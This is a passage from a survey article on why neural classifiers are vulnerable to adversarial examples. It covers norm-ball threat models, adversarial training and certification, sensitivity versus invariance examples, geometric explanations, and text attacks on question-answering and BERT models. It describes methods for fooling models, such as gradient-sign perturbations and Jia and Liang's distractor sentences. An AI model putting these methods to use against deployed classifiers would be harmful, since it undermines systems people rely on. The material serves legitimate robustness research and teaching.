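# Why neural classifiers are adversarially vulnerable: sensitivity, excessive invariance and the limits of norm-ball robustness

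## Classifiers, true labels and norm balls

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. Researchers have known since 2013 that someone who tries to fool such a network usually can, and they call an input built to do so an adversarial example. The best-known kind is a photograph with changes too faint to notice, which the network puts in a different class. In a less studied kind, someone changes the input's true class, for example by turning a handwritten 3 into a 5, and the network still outputs "3". Most defences address only the first failure, and some make the second worse.

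### Classifiers and their data

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image has one brightness value per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three values per pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the classifier as a function from this list to one number per class. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called the logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The predicted label is the class with the largest value, and that value is the network's confidence.

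High confidence does not indicate robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that ordinary image networks often reach 95% confidence or more, while networks trained to resist attacks reach only 60–70% on test images that they classify correctly.

Three image collections recur throughout the research:

- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers.
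- CIFAR-10: small colour pictures in ten classes such as horse, frog and truck, 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes, usually cut to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

A text classifier assigns labels in the same way, but its input is a sequence of words instead of pixels. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a tiny amount and has to replace it with another.

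### The oracle

Judging whether a prediction is wrong requires a true label. The dataset supplies one for each test image, but not for an image that an attacker has just altered. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a labelling oracle, O, a function that gives the true label of every possible input, or the symbol ⊥ if the input has no label (for example, television static when the task is to read digits). The oracle covers far more images than the dataset does, because people would agree on the labels of many images that no camera or scanner will ever produce. In practice, the oracle is a panel of people. In the paper's experiments, an altered digit counted as having a new label only if more than 70% of the panel agreed on that label.

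In the broadest sense, an adversarial example for a classifier f is any input x* that someone has made so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). This definition covers both failures and doesn't restrict where x* comes from. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a similarly broad definition, which includes an advertisement that a spammer draws from scratch to get past a filter.

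People would have to judge every candidate, and no panel could judge them fast enough. An attack program tries many candidates for each image, and a defence that trains on attacks repeats the search for every image it uses.

### Norm balls and threat models

Researchers therefore replace the oracle with an assumption that everything close enough to an input x with a known label y also has the label y. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. It lets a program score the classifier on inputs that no person has looked at, as long as they lie near a labelled one. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced this way of measuring as a toy problem with easy evaluation, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. The 2018 critique, which Goodfellow co-wrote, reports that it had not yet done so.

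"Close enough" needs a distance. Three are in common use, and each measures the list of differences between the old input and the new one:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that differ. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, whichever of the three colours has changed.)
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- ℓ∞ is the largest difference in any single entry.

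Suppose a four-pixel image changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.0) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.0). The differences are 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0, so the ℓ0 distance is 2, the ℓ2 distance is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4.

The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so the choice of norm matters a good deal. If every value changes by 8, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 used in the other standard CIFAR-10 test. Changing a single value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays within that ℓ2 ball but is about sixteen times too large for the ℓ∞ ball.

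None of these distances matches human vision, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledged when they adopted them. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice but which, for most images, is a large change in every such norm. The ball therefore excludes many changes that leave the true label intact. It can also include images with a different true label, since such an image may lie nearer to x than another image with the same label as x. Tramèr and colleagues call this condition distance-oracle misalignment.

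A norm ball is one example of a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make to the input. A full threat model also specifies the attacker's knowledge and goal. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers to queries. The goal may be a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the norm ball with what real attackers want. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the video or film it off a television, because the audience only needs to follow the fight. A spammer has no original image to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make changes that nobody could detect, and did not find a compelling one. Goodfellow added in a note of his own that research on small perturbations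 can still be useful basic science about neural networks, whatever its value for security. That seems the better defence of the norm ball, and most of the work on the causes of adversarial vulnerability has to rely on it.

### Robust error, adversarial training and certification

Inside a norm ball, a classifier's weakness comes down to one number, the robust error:

R(f, ε) = E( max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } )

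The term in braces equals 1 if the prediction differs from y, the label of the original input x, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over all changes Δ in the ball, so an input counts as an error if any of them makes the prediction differ from y. E averages the result over labelled inputs (x, y) from the data. Robust accuracy is one minus this average. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy, which is ordinary accuracy on unaltered inputs. The true label of the altered input, O(x + Δ), does not appear in the formula.

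Researchers can't check every point in a ball of 3,072 dimensions, so they run attacks. The fast gradient sign method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss (the training measure of how wrong an answer is), then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases it. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. An image counts as robust if the attacks fail on it. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the resulting robustness figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that three papers from 2017 and 2018 showed to be weaker than first reported.

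Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pose it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and L for the loss, which replaces the all-or-nothing error because the loss has a usable gradient. At each training step, projected gradient descent looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the program then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the original label y to the altered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that, with the customary ten-step attack, one round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

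Mądry and colleagues' networks kept an accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Gilmer and colleagues later tested the MNIST network under a different threat model, changing only background pixels, by any amount, and leaving the digit legible. Accuracy fell to 0%. Those images lie far outside the norm ball, so the result does not contradict Mądry and colleagues' claim, but it shows how narrow that claim was.

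Certified robustness relies on a proof instead of an attack. A typical method bounds how much each logit can change within the ball. If the bounds show that the logit for y stays the largest throughout, the prediction cannot change. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Tramèr and colleagues describe an MNIST network with certificates for 87% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. For those images, the network provably returns the original label even if every pixel shifts by up to 0.4 of the range from black to white. The proof applies only to f and does not establish whether the oracle would still assign the original label after such a shift.

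The standard record of progress is RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It tests every network with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, and also accepts attacks tailored to a particular defence. For CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the best robust accuracy in April 2026 was 73.71%, achieved by a network from Bartoldson and colleagues that trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% robust accuracy. A certified network has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

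Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives a higher record of 75.28%, the AutoAttack score of MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading network. A tailored attack lowered that score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Bunzel found no network newer than 2024 among the 98 robust ones in this category, so the record has stood for about two years.

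Accuracy on adversarial images may have less room to improve than it seems. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy on AutoAttack images would be about 90%. The shortfall came from images that no longer fitted their original label, including one of a horse that people no longer recognized as a horse. The study was small, and the images came from attacks on one network. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, a network could get a perfect score on such images only by giving labels that people reject about 10% of the time.

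### Sensitivity examples and invariance examples

Tramèr and colleagues define the two failures separately. Both definitions start from a radius ε and an input x that the classifier labels correctly, so f(x) = O(x) = y.

A **sensitivity example** is an input x* such that

1. f(x*) ≠ f(x), and
2. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

An **invariance example** is an input x* such that

1. f(x*) = f(x),
2. O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥, and
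3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The first definition leaves out the oracle and relies on the assumption that no change within the ball alters the true label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), which deals with text, explicitly requires that O(x*) = O(x), and from here on the term "sensitivity example" includes that condition. If the assumption held for every input, invariance examples could exist only outside the ball, separate from the sensitivity examples inside it.

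The symbol ⊥ in the second definition excludes images that the attacker has ruined, such as a 3 smeared into a blot, which has lost its label without gaining another. Without the limit on distance, any ordinary 8 that the classifier misreads as a 3 would count as an invariance example for every 3 in the dataset. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by much the same group, made the limit optional and required only that x* lie in the pre-image of x, the set of all inputs that produce the same output as x.

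Sensitivity examples are also called "perturbation-based", "oversensitive" and, by Chen and colleagues, "fickle". Invariance examples are also called "invariance-based", "overstable", "undersensitive" and "obstinate".

Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This is an extreme example of sensitivity, since the change has an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255 and no viewer can see it. Tramèr and colleagues showed excessive invariance by changing 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST 3, an ℓ0 distance of 20. People read the result as a 5, but excessively invariant classifiers still output 3.

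In Chen and colleagues' text cases, a version of the language model BERT classifies two questions as duplicates if they mean the same thing. It labelled "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. Changing "digital" in the first question to "digitized" flipped the label to non-duplicate, with 92.3% confidence. Changing "difference" to "sameness" instead left the label at duplicate and raised the confidence to 97.6%.

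Text has no obvious norm, so Chen and colleagues define the permitted changes by word lists. An attacker may replace any number of words with synonyms to find sensitivity examples, or a single word with an antonym to find invariance examples. This lets a program generate both kinds, which is hard to do for images without people. But the word lists, like the norm ball, are a substitute for the oracle, and they are sometimes wrong. For example, "race" and "competition" are synonyms, but not in a sentence about the whole race of humankind. Similarly, if a sentence says that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun, changing "great" to "bad" makes it odd, but it still implies that we should do something outdoors. Chen and colleagues accept some of these errors. They cite earlier human evaluations in which synonym swaps mostly preserved the label, and they chose tasks in which an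 antonym usually changes it.

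## 2013–2018: explanations from linearity and high dimension

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and gave a method for finding such examples. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network output l while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is intractable for a deep network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the label l.

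The method worked on every image tested, in small MNIST networks, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet and a very large network trained on YouTube stills. On MNIST, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

The examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Test images altered to fool a network trained on the first half raised the error of an identically built network trained on the second half to 5.9%. With random noise of about the same size, the error was 2.4%. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of matching size.

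Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets", too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals, that almost every image has one nearby. Early guesses at the cause also included the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, together with overfitting. Szegedy and colleagues already had results that fitted these ideas badly. A plain linear classifier with no hidden layers was as easy to fool as their deep networks. Adversarial examples made for one network could also fool another trained on entirely different images, which is hard to explain if they result from one network's overfitting.

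### The linear account

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the first explanation around and argued that networks are too linear. Their argument starts with a classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the input, w the list of weights and η the attacker's change, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

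The attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative, so that η = ε·sign(w). Every term of w·η is then positive, and the score shifts by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight is m, the shift is εmn. It grows with the number of inputs n, although no single input ever changes by more than ε.

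A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.02 and ε is the usual 8/255, an attacker can shift the classifier's score by 8/255 × 0.02 × 3,072, or about 1.93. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the terms would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be ε × 0.02 × √3,072, or about 0.035. Choosing the signs well therefore increases the shift by a factor of √n, here about 55. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 1.93 can change its answer from 73% confidence in one class to 72% confidence in the other.

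Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore applied the same formula to deep networks, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. This is the fast gradient sign method, and its success was their main evidence. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the error of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

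Goodfellow and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in two further experiments. In the first, they moved an image along the sign direction and recorded the network's logits. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches rather than scattered pockets. In the second, they trained a network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, while training on adversarial digits cut the error to 17.9%. The weak effect of random noise fits the arithmetic above, since random signs barely change a linear score.

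Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation in one direction fools them all. They tested this by giving adversarial digits made for a deep network to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points in input space. When the deep network and the linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity did not explain all of the shared mistakes.

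### What linearity leaves unexplained

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". But the explanation is incomplete, because a shift of 1.93 changes the label only if the original score is within 1.93 of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one answer to another. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) raises this objection and also claims that linear models don't suffer from adversarial examples at all under a norm limit. The 99% error on 3s and 7s refutes the claim about linear models.

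The narrower objection still holds, because the ordinary score w·x is also a sum of n terms and may grow with n just as the attacker's shift does. If it does, high dimension gives the attacker an advantage over random noise but not over the classifier's margin. A complete explanation must also show why training produces weights whose absolute values have such a large sum relative to the typical score, which the linear account doesn't explain.

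In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2015) proved an upper limit on the adversarial robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers. The limit depends on how distinguishable the classes are to a classifier of the given type, so their result attributes vulnerability to the task and the type of classifier rather than to the weights. When distinguishability is low, no classifier of that type is robust, even if it is accurate. They also proved that in high dimension, robustness to random noise can far exceed robustness to adversarial changes.

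Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero) are exactly linear within small regions of input space, but their slope can change at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient adversarial counterpart usually lie in different regions, and that a line in the adversarial direction crosses more borders than a line in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. It does refute the assumption that the network is a single linear function between the two images, but the loss can still increase steadily across many short linear segments, which is enough for the attack to work.

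### Two concentric spheres

Nobody can write down the true label of every possible photograph. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by inventing a task in which a formula gives the true label. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on, which depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

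They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and saw no errors. They then ran projected gradient descent from points on the inner sphere, constraining the search to the sphere instead of a norm ball so that the true label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Since these errors lie on the sphere, they also contradict the idea that adversarial examples exist only off the data distribution. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

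The reason lies in the shape of high-dimensional spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all of the surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface. An isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about which shapes have the least boundary for their size) says that the errors stay farthest from everything else if they form a single round cap at a pole. To cover 1% of the surface, though, the cap has to extend down to 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, a height of about 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it. In general the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

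Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million only raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, of three designs and with varying amounts of data, and compared them with this limit. Wherever they could estimate the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible. On this task, then, the networks' decision boundaries have no special defect that a better design could remove, because any network that makes errors will have them near most points.

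#### A network that ignores most of the input

The same paper includes a simpler network, which squares its hidden units and adds them up. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The ellipsoid fits between the two spheres only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data the network learned coefficients that all met this condition. With a million training points it again made no errors on 20 million test points, yet well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. For a typical input, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

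Gilmer and colleagues then went further and set some of the coefficients to zero. In 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that adds up the squares of only 38% of the coordinates has an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. The squares of 760 random coordinates predict the sum of all 2,000 squares so well that no feasible test would distinguish this classifier from one that uses every coordinate.

An attacker could exploit this easily by taking a typical point on the inner sphere and stretching the ignored coordinates by about 45%. The point moves by 0.36 and ends up on the outer sphere, so its true label changes but the classifier's output does not. This is an invariance example, and within a year researchers were constructing such points for trained networks. The case was originally used to show how well a model can generalize while misunderstanding its task. It is also an early sign of excessive invariance,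 in a network whose test accuracy was as high as anyone could measure.

Real images may not behave like the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of about 6.6 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. MNIST images vary mostly along a few directions, and errors at the far end of one of these are a long way from most digits. So the geometry of MNIST does not force errors to be as close as those networks make.

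### Concentration of measure

The spheres are an example of concentration of measure. A probability distribution is concentrated if, for any set containing at least half of the probability, almost all of the rest lies close to that set. Three papers from 2018 applied this to classifiers in general, each with its own assumption about the data.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that an attacker can push almost any input into a real error, where the prediction differs from the true label of the altered input. The result assumes only that the inputs come from a concentrated distribution and that the classifier has some fixed error rate, such as 1%. Concentration implies that the points within a short distance of an error make up at least half of the space, and that nearly all points are within a further short distance of that half.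 If an input consists of n independent parts, changing a number of them proportional to √n is enough. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images are concentrated.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the assumption that the classifier makes errors. Their images fill the cube of all pixel values between 0 and 1. For a class c, they assumed that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume to c, and that the probability density of c never exceeds some number U. (Later researchers have measured how much of input space real networks assign to each class.) A random image from class c is then either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance ε of an image with a different predicted label, with a probability of at least

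1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

U is smallest, at 1, when the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. The formula then gives at least 85% at ε = 0.5, the radius of the usual ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10, and over 99% at ε = 1. For the usual ℓ∞ test, with ε = 8/255, the result is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

The result depends on U, which is very large for real images. Their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so each class occupies a tiny part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues showed that this can completely cancel the effect of dimension. If we replace every pixel of an MNIST image with a b × b block of identical pixels, the number of dimensions rises by a factor of b², but the ℓ2 distances between images rise by a factor of b, and the best achievable robustness rises with them. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. MNIST enlarged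 to 56 × 56 has 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 has 3,072, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a more realistic assumption about images. They supposed that a smooth generator produces each image from a list of d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, much as image-generating networks do. Smooth here means that a change in the list changes the image by at most L times as much. If no class has more than half of the images, then at least

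1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2)

of all images are within distance η of one that the classifier labels differently. At η = 2L this is 83%. A typical image, suitably scaled, has a length of about √d, so with L fixed the necessary change shrinks relative to the image as d grows.

The result holds for any classifier, including human vision. If small changes don't fool people, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large d. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share most of their adversarial changes, which would explain transfer without relying on linearity.

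They then compared the bound with real networks. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a classifier can be fooled on at least a quarter of images by a change no larger than 10% of the image's norm. The measured figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the bound requires. Part of the gap may come from a loose estimate of L. But if the bound is anywhere near the true limit, geometry accounts for only a small part of the vulnerability of real networks.

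### Image resolution and untrained networks

The 2018 theorems left open whether real images are too tightly clustered for the bounds to apply, and whether resolution matters in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested both on three image collections: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures to be classified according to which program made them. They shrank each high-resolution original to several sizes, changing the number of pixels but not the content.

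To measure clustering, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies, and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions. A positive λ means the volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. For the seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. Densities this high make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues meaningless for perturbations of realistic size. The values of λ are rough, because the researchers had to pad each class with tens of thousands of flipped, rotated and filtered copies to measure its volume. However, the bound would be meaningless even if λ were a thousand times smaller than 0.80.

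Tight clustering means a robust classifier might exist, but networks did not become more robust as the clustering tightened. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, including adversarially trained ones, on images from 64 to 400 pixels on a side. They took the most robust network for each size and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images. From the smallest size to the largest, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and over 20 for the generated pictures.

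Higher resolution made the networks easier to fool, but in a fixed ℓ2 ball the networks for large images would seem more robust. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total ℓ2 length of the change grew, by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. If the extra pixels had made no difference, as in the MNIST thought experiment, the length would have grown by a factor of 6.25. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not say whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

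Some theorists have studied the design on its own, by removing the data and the training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any fixed depth and any width. These are convolutional networks, the standard type for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, brought the distance down to essentially the smallest possible, under these conditions:

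- The weights are random draws from a normal distribution with the usual scaling, and the network has had no training.
- The output is a single number, and its sign is the predicted class.
- The depth is constant, and the number of positions in the image is large.
- The number of channels (values stored at each position) does not grow too much from one layer to the next. It is never larger than the number of positions, and never smaller than a constant times the logarithm of that number.
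- The activation function is zero at zero and twice continuously differentiable, its first two derivatives are bounded, and its slopes at r and −r are never both close to zero. This excludes ReLU itself but allows smooth versions of it.
- No input value is larger than 1 in absolute size.

A single gradient step of constant length then flips the sign of the output with probability at least 95%. If most input values are not close to zero, the step is about ‖x‖/√N long, where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 length of the input and N is the number of input values.

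The proof resembles the linear account because it relies on the network being nearly linear around the input. The output is at most some constant a, the gradient has at least some length C, and within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by no more than C/3. Moving that far along a slope of at least 2C/3 changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign. The theorem does not cover trained networks, and training may change this near-linearity.

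An untrained network has also learned nothing about the true labels, so the theorem shows that the decision boundary is near whether or not the labels mean anything. The bounds of Shafahi and colleagues and of Fawzi and colleagues likewise count every change of predicted label, including those where the true label changes too, so they apply even to a perfect classifier. The linear account describes how much an attacker can change the network's output, but not where the boundary should be. All of these explanations concern the distance from an input to the boundary, not whether the boundary is in the right place. The sphere classifier that ignores 62% of its coordinates has no boundary in those directions, although the true boundary is only about 0.36 away.

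## 2017–2021: text models that ignore changes of meaning

Gilmer and colleagues built their sphere classifier to ignore most of its input. By 2017, text researchers had found a similar fault in ordinary trained models. The fault is easier to notice in text because changing one word can plainly change a sentence's meaning.

Most of this research concerns question answering. In the standard dataset, SQuAD, a model receives a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. The usual score, F1, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The models were small recurrent networks at first and versions of BERT from about 2019. Large language models have since replaced them, so the numbers below do not describe current models.

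### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wanted to know whether reading models understood a text or only matched words. The direct equivalent of an image attack would be to paraphrase the paragraph, but most automatic edits to a sentence change its meaning. They therefore left the paragraph and the question alone and added a sentence at the end that looks like an answer but belongs to a different question. They built it in four steps:

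1. A program changes the meaning of the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program takes a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
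4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

The program then tries every surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Across 16 published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. On four of these models, Jia and Liang also tried ungrammatical strings of ten words, and average F1 fell to 6.7%.

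People's F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but this score takes the worst result from up to five versions, so it also counts ordinary mistakes. With one randomly chosen distractor sentence, people scored 89.2%, while the 16 models scored between 30% and 56%. When the four main models answered incorrectly, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

Jia and Liang contrasted the overstability of reading models, which treat sentences with different meanings as the same, with the oversensitivity of image classifiers, which treat images with the same meaning as different. By the definitions used for images, however, a paragraph with a distractor is a sensitivity example, since the correct answer stays the same and the model's answer changes. The model is overstable in how it compares the question with each sentence, because it accepts a statement about NBC as an answer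 to a question about ABC. The same weakness can therefore show up as either failure, depending on which part of the input the attacker changes.

Retraining on distractors helped mostly against distractors of the same kind. Jia and Liang trained one model on paragraphs with distractors, which raised its F1 under attack from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%, against 34.3% for the original. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

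### Questions that models barely read

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) changed the question instead. They used integrated gradients to find out which words a model relied on. This method divides the change in the model's output among the input words by adding up gradients along a path from an empty question to the full one.

One of their models answered questions about photographs. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very", and it gave the same answer when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical". When they deleted every word except "color" from all the test questions, the model kept more than half of its normal accuracy of 61.1%. Much of this didn't depend on the remaining word, because the model kept 44.3% of its normal accuracy by guessing from the photograph alone. They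 also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood" or "tweet", and the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

These tests mix two cases that need separate treatment. The question about spherical bricks has a right answer other than "very", so the model is wrong to answer "very" again. A question about the colour of a childhood has no right answer, but this model had to choose one from a list of 3,000. The oracle would return ⊥ for such a question, and the formal definition of an invariance example excludes such inputs. In this case, an unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the missing words. Whether it is also an error depends on what the model should do with nonsense questions.

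The photograph model was also oversensitive. Adding the empty phrase "in not many words" before each question reduced its accuracy to 32.5%, and the worst of three such phrases reduced it to 19%. A similar attack reduced the accuracy of a model for questions about tables from 33.5% to 3.3%. That model had answered "which nation earned the most gold medals" by reading off the first row, which worked only because the table listed the winner first.

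Mudrakarta and colleagues also examined 1,000 of Jia and Liang's distractors, using a newer SQuAD model. Distractors that lacked a noun or adjective the model relied on failed to fool it 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. This fits the idea that the model's answers depend mainly on a few key words.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, stripped questions down on purpose. If x is the question, y the model's original answer and f the probability it assigns to that answer, the importance of word i is

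f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

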